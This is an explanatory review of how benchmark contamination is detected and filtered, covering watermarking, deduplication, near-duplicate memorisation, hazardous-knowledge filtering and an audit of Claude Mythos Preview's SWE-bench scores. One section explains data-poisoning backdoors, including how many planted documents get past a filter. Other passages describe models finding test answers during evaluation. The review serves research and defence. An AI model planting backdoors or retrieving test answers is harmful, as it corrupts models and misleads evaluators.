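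When Zarzecki and colleagues applied CoDeC to the training and test portions of the same Pile datasets, it flagged both portions every time. Similarly, after Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, the model's CoDeC score was also high on the others. CoDeC therefore seems to measure familiarity with a kind of text, and Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data. This makes CoDeC less sensitive to wording, and the score on the original MMLU still rose when they trained on altered versions. But many benchmarks include practice questions that developers may use, and CoDeC cannot distinguish training on those from training on the test.

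Valid comparison sets are hard to obtain. The surest way is to divide a pool of questions at random before training and withhold half, but that requires control over the training. A benchmark author could achieve the same by publishing a random half and keeping the other half secret. Another option is to commission a matching set, though most benchmarks don't have one. GSM1k, for example, was written to match GSM8K on how often people solve the problems, the number of steps, and the size of the answers.

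### Audits that are too small

An audit with a valid comparison can still find nothing because it tests too few items. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how many are needed. Let α be the share of a benchmark's items that the model has seen and m the number that the auditor tests. Let e be the difference between the detector's average scores for seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of its scores for unseen items. If the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detection, the smallest share the audit can detect is roughly

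α ≈ 2.49 / (e√m)

GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If e is 0.5, an audit of all of them can detect contamination only if the model has seen at least 14 percent of the benchmark. Detecting contamination of 1 percent would take about 250,000 questions, because halving the share the model has seen quadruples the number of questions needed. If the detector's scores for seen and unseen items have the same distribution, the audit can't detect contamination with any number of questions.

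A rough calculation suggests that such an audit needs far more questions to detect paraphrased copies than verbatim ones. If detector scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, the 21.16 percent in the table above corresponds to an e of about 1.5, and the 1.18 percent to about 0.06. If half of a benchmark has leaked, the auditor would then need about 11 questions to detect verbatim copies and more than 6,000 to detect paraphrased ones. The 6,000 figure is very uncertain, because 1.18 percent may not differ from guessing.

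Shihab and colleagues also tested the formula and found that it gave unreliable sample sizes when the recommended number of items was small. It failed in all nine test settings that passed their validity checks. They replaced it with a simulation of the actual test, which tends to recommend too many items rather than too few. In a separate experiment, they continued training a small Pythia model on data that included copies of questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Exact copies left the strongest signal, followed by paraphrases and then copies with shuffled words.

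*CleanScore* compared original and reworded versions of 200 GSM8K and 200 ARC-Challenge questions on five open models and found no sign of contamination in any. This is weak evidence that the models are clean, because when the researchers simulated a ten-point advantage on the published wording, their rule for declaring contamination detected it in only 5 to 11 percent of audits. The confidence intervals are more informative. For four of the ten combinations of model and benchmark, they rule out an advantage of more than about five points on the published wording, but none rules out a gain from contamination that carries over to other wordings.

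Too little data can also make a comparison invalid. The third method that Zarzecki and colleagues tested uses a language model to generate the unseen set, so the auditor doesn't need to find one. With 2,000 documents from each dataset, about the size of a benchmark, it detected none of 16 training sets and wrongly flagged four of 16 unseen ones. With nearly all the data, it detected seven training sets and raised no false alarms. The small sample was not enough to train a good generator, and a simple classifier could easily tell the generated text from the real text. Zarzecki and colleagues call the method underpowered, which explains the missed training sets, but the four false alarms came from this mismatch between generated and real text.

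### Signals planted in advance

Benchmark authors can make detection easier by watermarking the questions before publishing them. Unlike a canary string, a watermark is a statistical pattern in the wording itself, and a model learns this pattern when it trains on the text.

In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) have a language model reword each benchmark question. Before each new token, a secret key and the two previous tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the program makes green tokens more likely. In one reworded question, "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", 73 percent of the tokens are green, but a reader without the key sees an ordinary question.

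To test a suspect model, researchers feed it the watermarked questions and record which token it assigns the highest probability at each position. A model that has never seen the questions should choose green tokens about half the time. One that has trained on them will choose green more often, because it has learned some of the wording. The p-value is the probability of getting at least that many green tokens if the watermark had no influence on the model. The paper also describes it as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean, which is a different quantity. The test needs no unseen comparison set, so it avoids the problems of the previous two methods.

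Sander and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens and inserted the watermarked benchmarks up to 16 times. The table shows the p-value and, in brackets, the gain in accuracy in percentage points.

| Copies in training | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (4.3) | 0.06 (3.1) | 0.000002 (5.1) |
| 8 | 0.000003 (9.5) | 0.00003 (9.9) | Under 10⁻¹² (10.2) |
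| 16 | Under 10⁻¹² (18.2) | Under 10⁻¹² (24.9) | Under 10⁻¹² (23.5) |

The test detects every gain of about ten points with near certainty. It is less reliable for small gains on small benchmarks. ARC-Challenge has about a fifth as many tokens as the MMLU sample, and four copies of it give a p-value of 0.06, which most researchers would not treat as evidence.

To use this method, benchmark authors must watermark the questions before release, keep the key secret and check that each question still makes sense, because the program sometimes garbles one. Mathematics and code are difficult to watermark because there are few ways to reword them. Authors cannot usefully add a watermark to a benchmark that is already public, since developers may have trained on the original wording. The test also requires the model's next-token predictions, so the developer of a closed model has to run the test.

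Sander and colleagues designed the watermark for accidental contamination. They acknowledge that someone could weaken it by rewording the questions, but they did not measure whether it survives paraphrase. A paraphrase replaces many of the tokens that carry the pattern, and a translation replaces nearly all of them. They did not test deduplication of the training data either. It would weaken the signal, but it would also reduce the gain in score.

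*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) presents a method for people who want to prove that a developer trained on their documents. The owner inserts something distinctive, such as a rare word, an invented phrase, an unusual claim or a code comment, and later checks whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar text. The reported AUROC is 90.2 percent without countermeasures, 86.4 percent after the whole text is paraphrased and 89.1 percent after MinHash deduplication.

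These numbers come from a simulation, and no language model was trained on any of the text. Weinberg assumed that 31 percent of the signals would survive full paraphrase and 73 percent would survive deduplication, then drew random scores from a formula. The results depend on these assumptions and contain noise of about one percentage point, since paraphrasing a tenth of the text appeared to raise the AUROC to 91.1. Whether planted signals survive paraphrase in a real model is still unknown. SIGIL would also suit benchmarks poorly, because an invented claim or an odd phrase in a test question could change its answer or confuse the models taking the test.

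## Filters that remove other unwanted training text

Developers also filter training data to stop models from reciting private or copyrighted text, learning dangerous subjects, or picking up behaviour that an attacker has planted. To prevent recitation, they mostly use the deduplication methods described earlier. These methods miss many altered copies, and researchers have measured how much those copies contribute to recitation. Filters for dangerous subjects work differently and make different mistakes. The case against relying on deduplication to remove planted documents is based mostly on inference.

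### Repetition and verbatim recall

Each time a model trains on a passage, it becomes a little more likely to produce that exact sequence of tokens. After enough repetitions, the model may recite the passage when given its opening words. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeated text from a model's input, summarises two earlier findings. Memorisation rises log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from ten copies to 100 adds about as much as going from one to ten. Lee and colleagues reduced verbatim memorisation about tenfold by removing long repeated passages.

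Wei and colleagues inserted texts up to 256 times into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models memorised a text less well when the training set was larger.

Deduplication normally leaves one copy of a text, so the model still trains on it. *AttenMIA* (2026) describes an attack that uses a model's attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, to tell whether a text was in the training data. The attack worked almost as well on Pythia models trained on deduplicated data as on the original Pythia models. This is compatible with the tenfold reduction, because detecting that a model was trained on a text is easier than getting it to reproduce the text.

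### How much altered copies contribute

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* compares the effects of near-duplicates and exact copies. The researchers generated 200 passages of 100 tokens and randomly selected half. They inserted each selected passage into a public-domain book ten times, once unchanged and nine times altered, and trained an existing model on the books. They then measured how well signals such as the model's loss distinguished the original wording of the inserted passages from those left out.

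They repeated this with one to ten exact copies to get a scale for comparison. If nine altered copies had the effect of 4.5 exact ones, for example, each altered copy would count as 0.5 of an exact copy. The table shows results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

| Alteration to the 100-token passage | Effect relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
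| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| Pieces shuffled, reversing the order of 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| 10-token pieces shuffled, reversing half of token pairs | 0.44 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrased by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
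| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Replacing tokens had similar effects in three other small models. In all four models, a copy with 10 tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy.

Inserting a single token between 20-token pieces hardly weakens memorisation, but it defeats common deduplication rules. The longest run shared with the original is 20 tokens, so a rule that deletes repeated passages of 50 tokens misses it. Even if the passage were a whole document, its Jaccard similarity to the original would be only 0.69 with five-token shingles, below the usual threshold of 0.8. When the researchers scattered the 20-token pieces separately through the training data, the effect fell to 0.48. The model therefore links the pieces across the inserted tokens as well as memorising each one.

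Paraphrases contribute much less, and their effect depends on how much of the original wording they keep. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared an average of 29 four-token runs with the original, compared with eight for Llama's. A copy garbled by replacing 15 tokens at random still counted as 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. The researchers conclude that this kind of memorisation depends mainly on wording, not meaning. Missing a paraphrase is therefore less serious when a filter is meant to prevent recitation than when it is meant to protect a benchmark, because a paraphrase can teach the model the benchmark's answer.

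That reasoning does not extend to all private information. A model trained on a reworded medical record could learn the diagnosis without memorising the original sentences, and the experiment in the table would not detect it. The models in that experiment were also small, and the researchers acknowledge that larger ones trained from scratch may behave differently. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue that as models become more capable, texts with the same meaning, such as translations, increasingly act like exact duplicates.

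### Near-duplicates left after deduplication

The same researchers searched for near-duplicates in SlimPajama, a public dataset of 627 billion tokens. Its developers had already removed nearly half of the original data by deduplicating whole documents. The researchers chose 100 passages that still occurred about 1,000 times each, searched 5 percent of the dataset for near-duplicates of them, and extrapolated to the whole dataset. On average, a passage had about 4,000 near-duplicates within 14 edits of it, and more than 20,000 within 50.

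A near-duplicate with up to 14 edits has at least 0.6 times the effect of an exact copy. If these effects add up, the 4,000 near-duplicates have at least the same effect as 2,400 exact copies, and deleting all 1,000 exact copies would remove less than a third of the total effect. The experiment with nine altered copies cannot confirm that the effects add up at this scale.

Deleting every near-duplicate that shares a 50-token run with the passage would still leave about 2,500 near-duplicates within 20 edits of it. Lowering the threshold to 20 tokens would catch more of them but would also delete more useful text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer pipeline that removes exact copies and then MinHash matches, most of them checked by edit distance. This pipeline can also miss a passage shared by two otherwise different documents.

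The 100 passages were unusually repetitive, though more than 700,000 passages in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times. Many near-duplicates are also harmless, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow one template. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, an announcement from Imperial College London, gives a more worrying but hypothetical example, which the researchers did not test. Several colleagues on a confidential project each paste a different version of the same material into a chatbot. If the developer trains on those conversations, deduplication may keep every version.

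### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning about biological threats. They focused mainly on open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove safeguards the developer added after training.

Their filter has two stages. For the first, a language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the subject, and the team dropped those that were too common in general biology, leaving 6,178. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. The rest, about 8 percent, go to the second stage, a small neural network classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents. Building and running the filter took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the model.

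In tests on labelled documents, the word list caught 98 percent of the hazardous ones, but only 44 to 58 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The classifier is meant to restore the harmless ones. The team set its threshold very low because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping hazardous text.

The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text filtered with either the full filter or the word list alone. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of related but less dangerous knowledge, excluding 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In a second test, they compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer when it did not see the options together. Random guessing would score 25 percent on both tests. The last column shows the average score on four general benchmarks.

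| Filter | Multiple choice | Options not shown | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list alone | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list alone, with the classifier added in the final stage of training | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Filtering reduced scores to about the level of guessing when the answer options were not shown. Multiple-choice scores stayed about ten points above guessing, perhaps because the models had learned general strategies for choosing among options. General ability hardly changed. The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the relevant papers, more than ten times the amount earlier safeguards had withstood.

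But a filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt, for example from a search tool. Filtering also seems to work less well against tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because tendencies, unlike scientific facts, do not depend on precise knowledge from a small set of documents.

### Why a topic filter makes different mistakes

A duplicate detector compares a document with a particular text, while a topic filter looks for signs of a subject. A paraphrase that shares no 13-gram with the original may still contain the technical terms that the topic filter looks for.

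O'Brien and colleagues' tests support this. They had a language model rewrite hazardous papers as lectures, exams and articles, and their published figures imply that these rewrites made up about three-quarters of the hazardous documents in one test. The word list still caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents in that test, but the single 8-gram rule caught less than 1 percent of the benchmark questions that Dekoninck and colleagues had heavily reworded. The comparison is loose, because O'Brien and colleagues' rewrites were not meant to avoid detection.

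Padding should not help much either, because the word list counts terms anywhere in a document. The classifier scores long documents in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk exceeds the threshold.

A topic filter is more likely to miss a whole category of documents. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on them may do worse on other kinds of text. To reduce this problem, they added the rewrites and about 75,000 web documents labelled by a language model. A filter built from English papers might still miss most documents in another language, and the 98 percent figure would not reflect those misses, because the test documents came from the same sources as the training examples.

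A duplicate detector wrongly flags stock phrases as copies, while a topic filter removes legitimate work on the subject it targets, such as ordinary virology. The word list alone removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training data.

### Planted documents

An attacker who publishes text on the web may be able to give a model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The backdoor, which made the models produce gibberish, worked at every size with 250 documents but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

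Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the data. This was also true in fine-tuning, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that a larger training set weakens memorisation of a given text. The results may differ because Souly and colleagues mostly increased model size along with the data, and larger models learn from fewer examples. But the backdoor was also about equally effective when they halved or doubled the data for their two smallest models. Another possible reason is that ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so training on more of it does little to undo the association.

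Souly and colleagues did not test whether these backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor.

Their main experiments did not test deduplication as a defence either, and they leave data filtering to future work. Deduplication would in principle help if the planted documents were close copies of one another, but not if they shared little wording. Decontamination starts from a list of test items, whereas a developer looking for planted text usually doesn't know the trigger.

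*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* raises the related possibility that someone could use near-duplicates to make a model memorise misinformation despite deduplication, though the researchers did not try this. They also point out that benchmark authors could use the same effect to create canary strings that survive deduplication.

### How much each filter can afford to miss

When the aim is to save computation, a missed duplicate wastes only the computation used to train on it. A few misses also have little effect on a benchmark score, because the score is an average. One leaked question changes a GSM8K score by at most 0.08 percentage points.

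A filter meant to stop a model from reciting its training text has to catch more of the copies. Memorisation rises log-linearly with the number of copies, so reducing 1,000 copies of a passage to ten removes only about two-thirds of the effect of repetition. That may be enough for a news article, but a password or home address can do harm if the model reveals it once.

A filter for hazardous knowledge can probably miss some documents and still work. O'Brien and colleagues' word list missed about 2 percent of hazardous test documents, yet the filtered models scored close to guessing when they could not see the options. Fine-tuning on thousands of relevant papers did not fully restore the knowledge, so a model would probably learn little from a few hundred missed documents.

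The same 2 percent could be enough for an attacker. If the attacker plants 250 documents, about five get through, far fewer than the 100 that failed to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. But planting 12,500 would get about 250 through, enough for the backdoor to work. To let only 100 through, the filter would have to catch 99.2 percent. Planting that many may be feasible, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text.

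## What a benchmark score can be trusted to show

Developers often report that a filter found little overlap between a benchmark and their training data, and readers take this to mean that the score is clean. That inference needs five premises:

- The filter compared the benchmark with all of the training data.
- The filter recognises a test item however someone has reworded it.
- Any text it missed is too scarce, or came too early in training, to raise the score.
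- A duplicate raises the score only on the item it duplicates.
- The model could get the answers only from text that resembles the test items.

The premise about rewording is false for every text-matching pipeline that Spiesberger and colleagues rebuilt. The other premises hold in some cases. The Olmo 3 team filtered its data but still trained on verbatim copies of ZebraLogic. Models largely forget a few copies seen early in pretraining, but they have little time to forget what they see in fine-tuning. Training on duplicates of half of MuSR raised scores on the other half as much as on the duplicated half, but Bordt and colleagues found no such gain on multiple-choice questions. The last premise fails if the model trained on the document a question was written from, or can look up the answer during the test.

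A low overlap figure can therefore mean clean data or a weak filter. Suppose a filter catches every verbatim copy but only 5 percent of reworded ones, and two benchmarks have 1,000 items each. Ten items in each benchmark have verbatim copies in the training data, and another 200 items in the second have reworded copies. The filter will report about 1 percent overlap for the first benchmark and 2 percent for the second, although the true shares are 1 and 21 percent.

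*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of evaluation and safety research, recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the method used and the access available. It also warns that finding a test item in the training data does not prove that the item affected the model's answer.

### Scores on the clean subset

The usual remedy is to report a second score that excludes items with detected overlap. Suppose a model would have scored 60 percent on a 1,000-question benchmark without contamination. Training on verbatim copies of 100 questions raises its accuracy on those to 100 percent, and training on paraphrases of another 200 raises its accuracy on those to 75 percent. Practice with this type of question raises its accuracy on the remaining 700 to 65 percent.

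The model's overall score is 70.5 percent. If the filter finds only the verbatim copies, the score on the "clean" subset is 67.2 percent, and the developer concludes that contamination added about three points when it actually added more than ten. A perfect filter would lower the clean score to 65 percent, which is still five points too high because training on the duplicates also raised accuracy on questions that had none.

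On MuSR, the clean subset would reveal nothing at all, because both halves gained equally.

A gap between the two scores is also ambiguous. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates, so removing the duplicated problems leaves a harder test. A model could score lower on it without having gained anything from contamination.

### Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview

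Anthropic published a more ambitious version of this analysis in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It looked for signs of memorisation in the model's answers rather than for test items in the training data.

The analysis covers three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from bugs and feature requests in open-source software. The model receives a description of an issue and the code as it was before programmers fixed it. It passes if its changes satisfy a set of tests it cannot see. The programmers' own fix, called the gold patch, is public, so it can easily end up in training data. Anthropic found some signs of memorisation in all three versions despite having filtered its data. In one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the gold patch and reproduced its exact helper functions. (Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes one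 of the three, SWE-bench Pro, as having no public leakage of the correct solutions, which is hard to reconcile with this finding.)

Anthropic had a Claude model compare every solution with the gold patch and rate the probability of memorisation from 0 to 1. The model looked for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where other approaches would have worked. Anthropic told it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also flagged long comments copied word for word. If either check flagged any attempt by any of the models compared, Anthropic removed the problem for all of them.

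It then recalculated the scores at every possible threshold. At the reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8 to 15 percent of each benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The last column of the table shows the full lead minus those 3.5 points.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Smallest possible lead after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
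| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 |

Anthropic concludes that memorisation does not explain the improvement. It also cites gains on internal benchmarks that are in no training corpus.

However, when Anthropic relaxed the filter and returned the suspect problems to the test, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. The suspect problems were therefore harder than the rest for the older models but not for Mythos Preview. If removing 15 percent of a benchmark cut the lead by 3.5 points, the lead on the removed problems must have been about 23 points larger than on the others. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorised some of these harder problems. But a more capable model would also do especially well on hard problems, so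 the pattern does not show which explanation is right.

### A simulated objection

In *anthropic-error*, the GitHub user kmdupr33 published code for a simulation that challenges the argument. The code has no accompanying explanation, but the objection is clear from its design. The simulated Opus 4.6 solves 80 percent of 500 problems. The simulated Mythos Preview solves the same problems and half of those Opus failed, and all of these extra solutions get higher memorisation ratings. Its lead therefore comes entirely from memorisation, and a sound analysis should show the lead disappearing as the filter becomes stricter.

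In the simulation, Mythos Preview's average lead over Opus, calculated from the code's probabilities, falls from 10 points without filtering to 8.9 points at the strictest thresholds. The lead remains because the code filters each model by its own ratings. A problem that Mythos Preview memorised is removed from its own total but still counts as a failure in Opus's.

Anthropic describes a different rule, under which a problem flagged for any model is removed for all of them. Applying that rule to the same simulated data cuts the lead to about 4.5 points at a threshold of 0.7, 2.7 points at 0.5 and zero at the strictest thresholds. Anthropic reports that the real lead stayed substantial throughout, apart from noise when very few problems remained. So the objection fails against the method Anthropic describes in the text. The caption to its graph is less clear and could be read as keeping a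 problem if any model had a low rating. Under that rule, the simulated lead would stay at 10 points and the objection would succeed.

A more serious weakness of the analysis is that a stable lead could reflect either real improvement or an auditor that cannot recognise memorisation. If the auditor's ratings were unrelated to memorisation, filtering would remove problems at random and the lead would not change at any threshold. The simulation leaves out this possibility by assuming that memorised solutions get higher ratings. Anthropic concedes that its detectors are imperfect, but its contamination analysis gives no error rates for them.

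### What the auditor could miss

A model can benefit from training on a fix without copying it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a problem from Django, a web framework, in which the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only", but the task description does not explicitly state this requirement. While solving it, GPT-5.2 recalled from the release notes that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. If a model recalls only the parameter's name and writes the rest of the code itself, an auditor will find little evidence of that training in the code.

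OpenAI reviewed 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found that 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve, usually because the tests required details missing from the description.

Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems per run. Even if all of those were among the 82 that OpenAI considered close to impossible, it still passed at least 51 of the 82, which account for ten points of its score. Some of these may be easier than OpenAI thought, since a programmer who knows a project's conventions can sometimes guess a name. Opus 4.6 failed about 96 problems, which could include all 82. If they do, at least ten points of Mythos Preview's 13-point lead come from problems on which remembering the real fix is a large advantage.

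OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too, and its *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes OpenAI's retraction of the recommendation and describes the poster's own audit of the full set, which estimates that 15 to 24 percent of tasks are unsolvable. The post also notes that some tests require the exact class names the maintainers used, which a model would have to guess or remember.

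### Charts and exam questions

Anthropic also examined CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. It had filtered the images out of its training data, but most of the question-and-answer pairs were still there as text. It therefore rewrote 100 items so that the correct answer changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, and Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to the scores.

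This is good evidence against simple recall of answers, because a model that had memorised the original answer would get the new question wrong. But if all three models did better, the new questions may have been easier, which could hide a modest benefit from memorisation. The test also cannot detect familiarity with the chart itself, which would help with both versions of the question.

Anthropic published no score for MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions with images. It found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in its training data, mostly from textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents. Few of the questions could easily be rewritten at the same difficulty, and testing only those would have biased the score. Anthropic could not estimate the effect of contamination, so leaving out the score was the right decision, and other developers could do the same.

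### What each remedy closes

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types according to how the information reaches the model:

- *Direct*: the model trained on the test item in some form, including a paraphrase or translation.
- *Derivative*: it trained on the document from which someone wrote the item, such as a medical case report.
- *Temporal*: it trained on text that reveals an outcome it is supposed to predict.
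- *Distributional*: the items are new, but the training data contains so many of the same pattern that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
- *Acquired*: the model finds the answer during the test, for example in a leftover file or on the web.

They argue that keeping the test private prevents only direct contamination. A private set of medical questions drawn from published case reports is contaminated from the start because the reports are on the web. The table compares keeping the test private with four other remedies.

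| Remedy | What it prevents or reveals | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Prevents direct contamination while it stays private | The other four types |
| Questions written after the training cutoff | Prevents direct contamination, and derivative and temporal contamination if the subject matter is also new | Distributional and acquired |
| Regenerated variants | Prevents recall of specific answers | Skill limited to the template, and acquired answers |
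| Control benchmark from the same domain | Reveals gains that do not extend beyond the benchmark | The cause of the gains |
| Open training data | Lets outsiders look for all the types that arise in training | Acquired |

Each remedy also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot inspect a private test for flaws like those in SWE-bench. New questions stay new only until the next model's training cutoff, and Ulurmak and Kurban point out that replacing questions makes it harder to compare scores over time. They suggest combining a stable core of questions with a hidden set that changes regularly.

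A model that has learned a benchmark's template will do well on both the original items and regenerated variants with new names or numbers, as the fine-tuned Olmo 3 probably would on fresh MuSR stories. Angulo and colleagues recommend comparing the two scores and treating a gap as evidence of distributional contamination, but this comparison would miss such a model.

A control benchmark can detect this kind of gain, and Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting one alongside each benchmark. The model must score well above chance on the control, and the control must test the same skill as the benchmark, which their own controls for MuSR and ZebraLogic did not achieve. Training on the control as well would hide the problem.

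Open training data is the only remedy in the table that lets outsiders check the developer's claims about filtering, though it doesn't prevent contamination by itself. Spiesberger and colleagues also want developers to keep training and test data strictly separate, with the separation verified on open data. They say nobody has tried this yet. They also warn that readers who treat Olmo 3's contamination as unusual would discourage developers from being open.

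None of the five remedies stops a model from finding answers during the test. Preventing this requires restricting the model's access and reading its transcripts. When Mythos Preview took Humanity's Last Exam with web search, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model search the transcripts for retrieved answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong.

### A disclosure form and its reliability

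Angulo and colleagues propose publishing each score with a short form that covers results for subgroups of items, the computation and number of attempts allowed, the controls for each type of contamination, and whether others can regenerate the test. For each type of contamination, the developer or evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An "unknown" should come with a reason: nobody outside the developer could check, nobody did check, or the answer is confidential. The form is more informative than a single overlap percentage because it separates threats that someone has examined from those that nobody has considered.

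Angulo and colleagues also tested whether outsiders can apply the categories by comparing their two coders' readings of published documents. On the 29 documents coded after a pilot round, agreement on the eight items ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, with a median of 0.21, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When one coder recoded five documents, agreement with the earlier codes was 0.84.

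The zeros for derivative and distributional contamination are misleading. Almost no document mentioned either category, so the coders mostly agreed that the information was absent, and such agreement raises this statistic very little. The result for acquired contamination is a real problem. The coders gave the same code only 55 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether the category applied.

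Angulo and colleagues have since added rules to settle these cases but have not tested them. They also have not tested whether evaluators can reliably fill in the form for their own scores, which should be easier than inferring the answers from someone else's report. For now, the five types are more useful as a checklist than as a measure of how well companies disclose. None of the 38 documents in the final analysis addressed all five.

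### Which uses of a score survive contamination

A contaminated model can still be highly capable. Mythos Preview scored 97.6 percent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after its training cutoff, compared with 42.3 percent for Opus 4.6. Three AI models, two of them Anthropic's, graded the proofs, but the final score was the lowest that any of them gave. Mythos Preview could not have memorised those proofs, so the signs of memorisation on SWE-bench do not mean that it lacks real ability. Spiesberger and colleagues also caution against reading their results as debunking language models.

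Spiesberger and colleagues also consider the objection that developers may not need models that generalise to unfamiliar tasks, because they can train on every common task instead. Someone who wants a short Python function does not care whether the model was trained on a hundred similar ones. They accept this objection as valid, but reply that developers who take this approach should say so, because readers of a benchmark score normally assume that the test was separate from the training data. They add that a model that handles everything similar to its training data may still fail on new kinds of task.

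The objection is a stronger argument for practising on similar problems than for memorising solutions. Users benefit if a model has learned to solve a type of problem, but nobody needs it to repeat a fix that Django's programmers have already made. The strength of the argument also depends on what the score is used for.

If one model was trained more than another on a type of task, it may really be the better choice for that task, and comparing their scores is a fair guide for a buyer whose work resembles the benchmark. The comparison is a poor guide when the work is unfamiliar or when one model has memorised more of the answers. Anthropic's filtering is most useful for comparing models, because removing the same problems for every model makes the ranking more reliable, although it cannot show what each model would have scored without contamination.

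Developers also use scores to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that software engineering was a key part of the "Medium" level for model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model that learned a dangerous task through practice can still carry it out, so a score gained by practicing on the benchmark still matters when the concern is that specific task. Such a score is weak evidence of how the model would act in situations nobody prepared it for.

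It also matters whether an error raises or lowers a score. Contamination makes a model look more capable and tends to trigger safeguards early, while broken tests make it look less capable and can trigger them late. SWE-bench Verified has both problems. When a model must reach a certain score before people may rely on it, in medicine for example, contamination is the dangerous error.

The objection protects forecasts least, because they use scores to predict performance on tasks that models cannot yet do. In *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an online discussion of the card, one commenter converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. By this method, Mythos Preview's 13-point gain over Opus 4.6 raised the horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours, which implies a doubling every 24 days. On average, each doubling required solving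 only 26 more problems, so the 51 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible could account for most of the increase. The commenter had never published the method, because nobody knows the highest score a model could honestly achieve on the benchmark.

*How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview about three months ahead of the recent trend on SWE-bench Pro, but only a month or two ahead on average across many high-quality benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro has many broken tasks and some signs of memorisation, so the average is the safer basis for a forecast.

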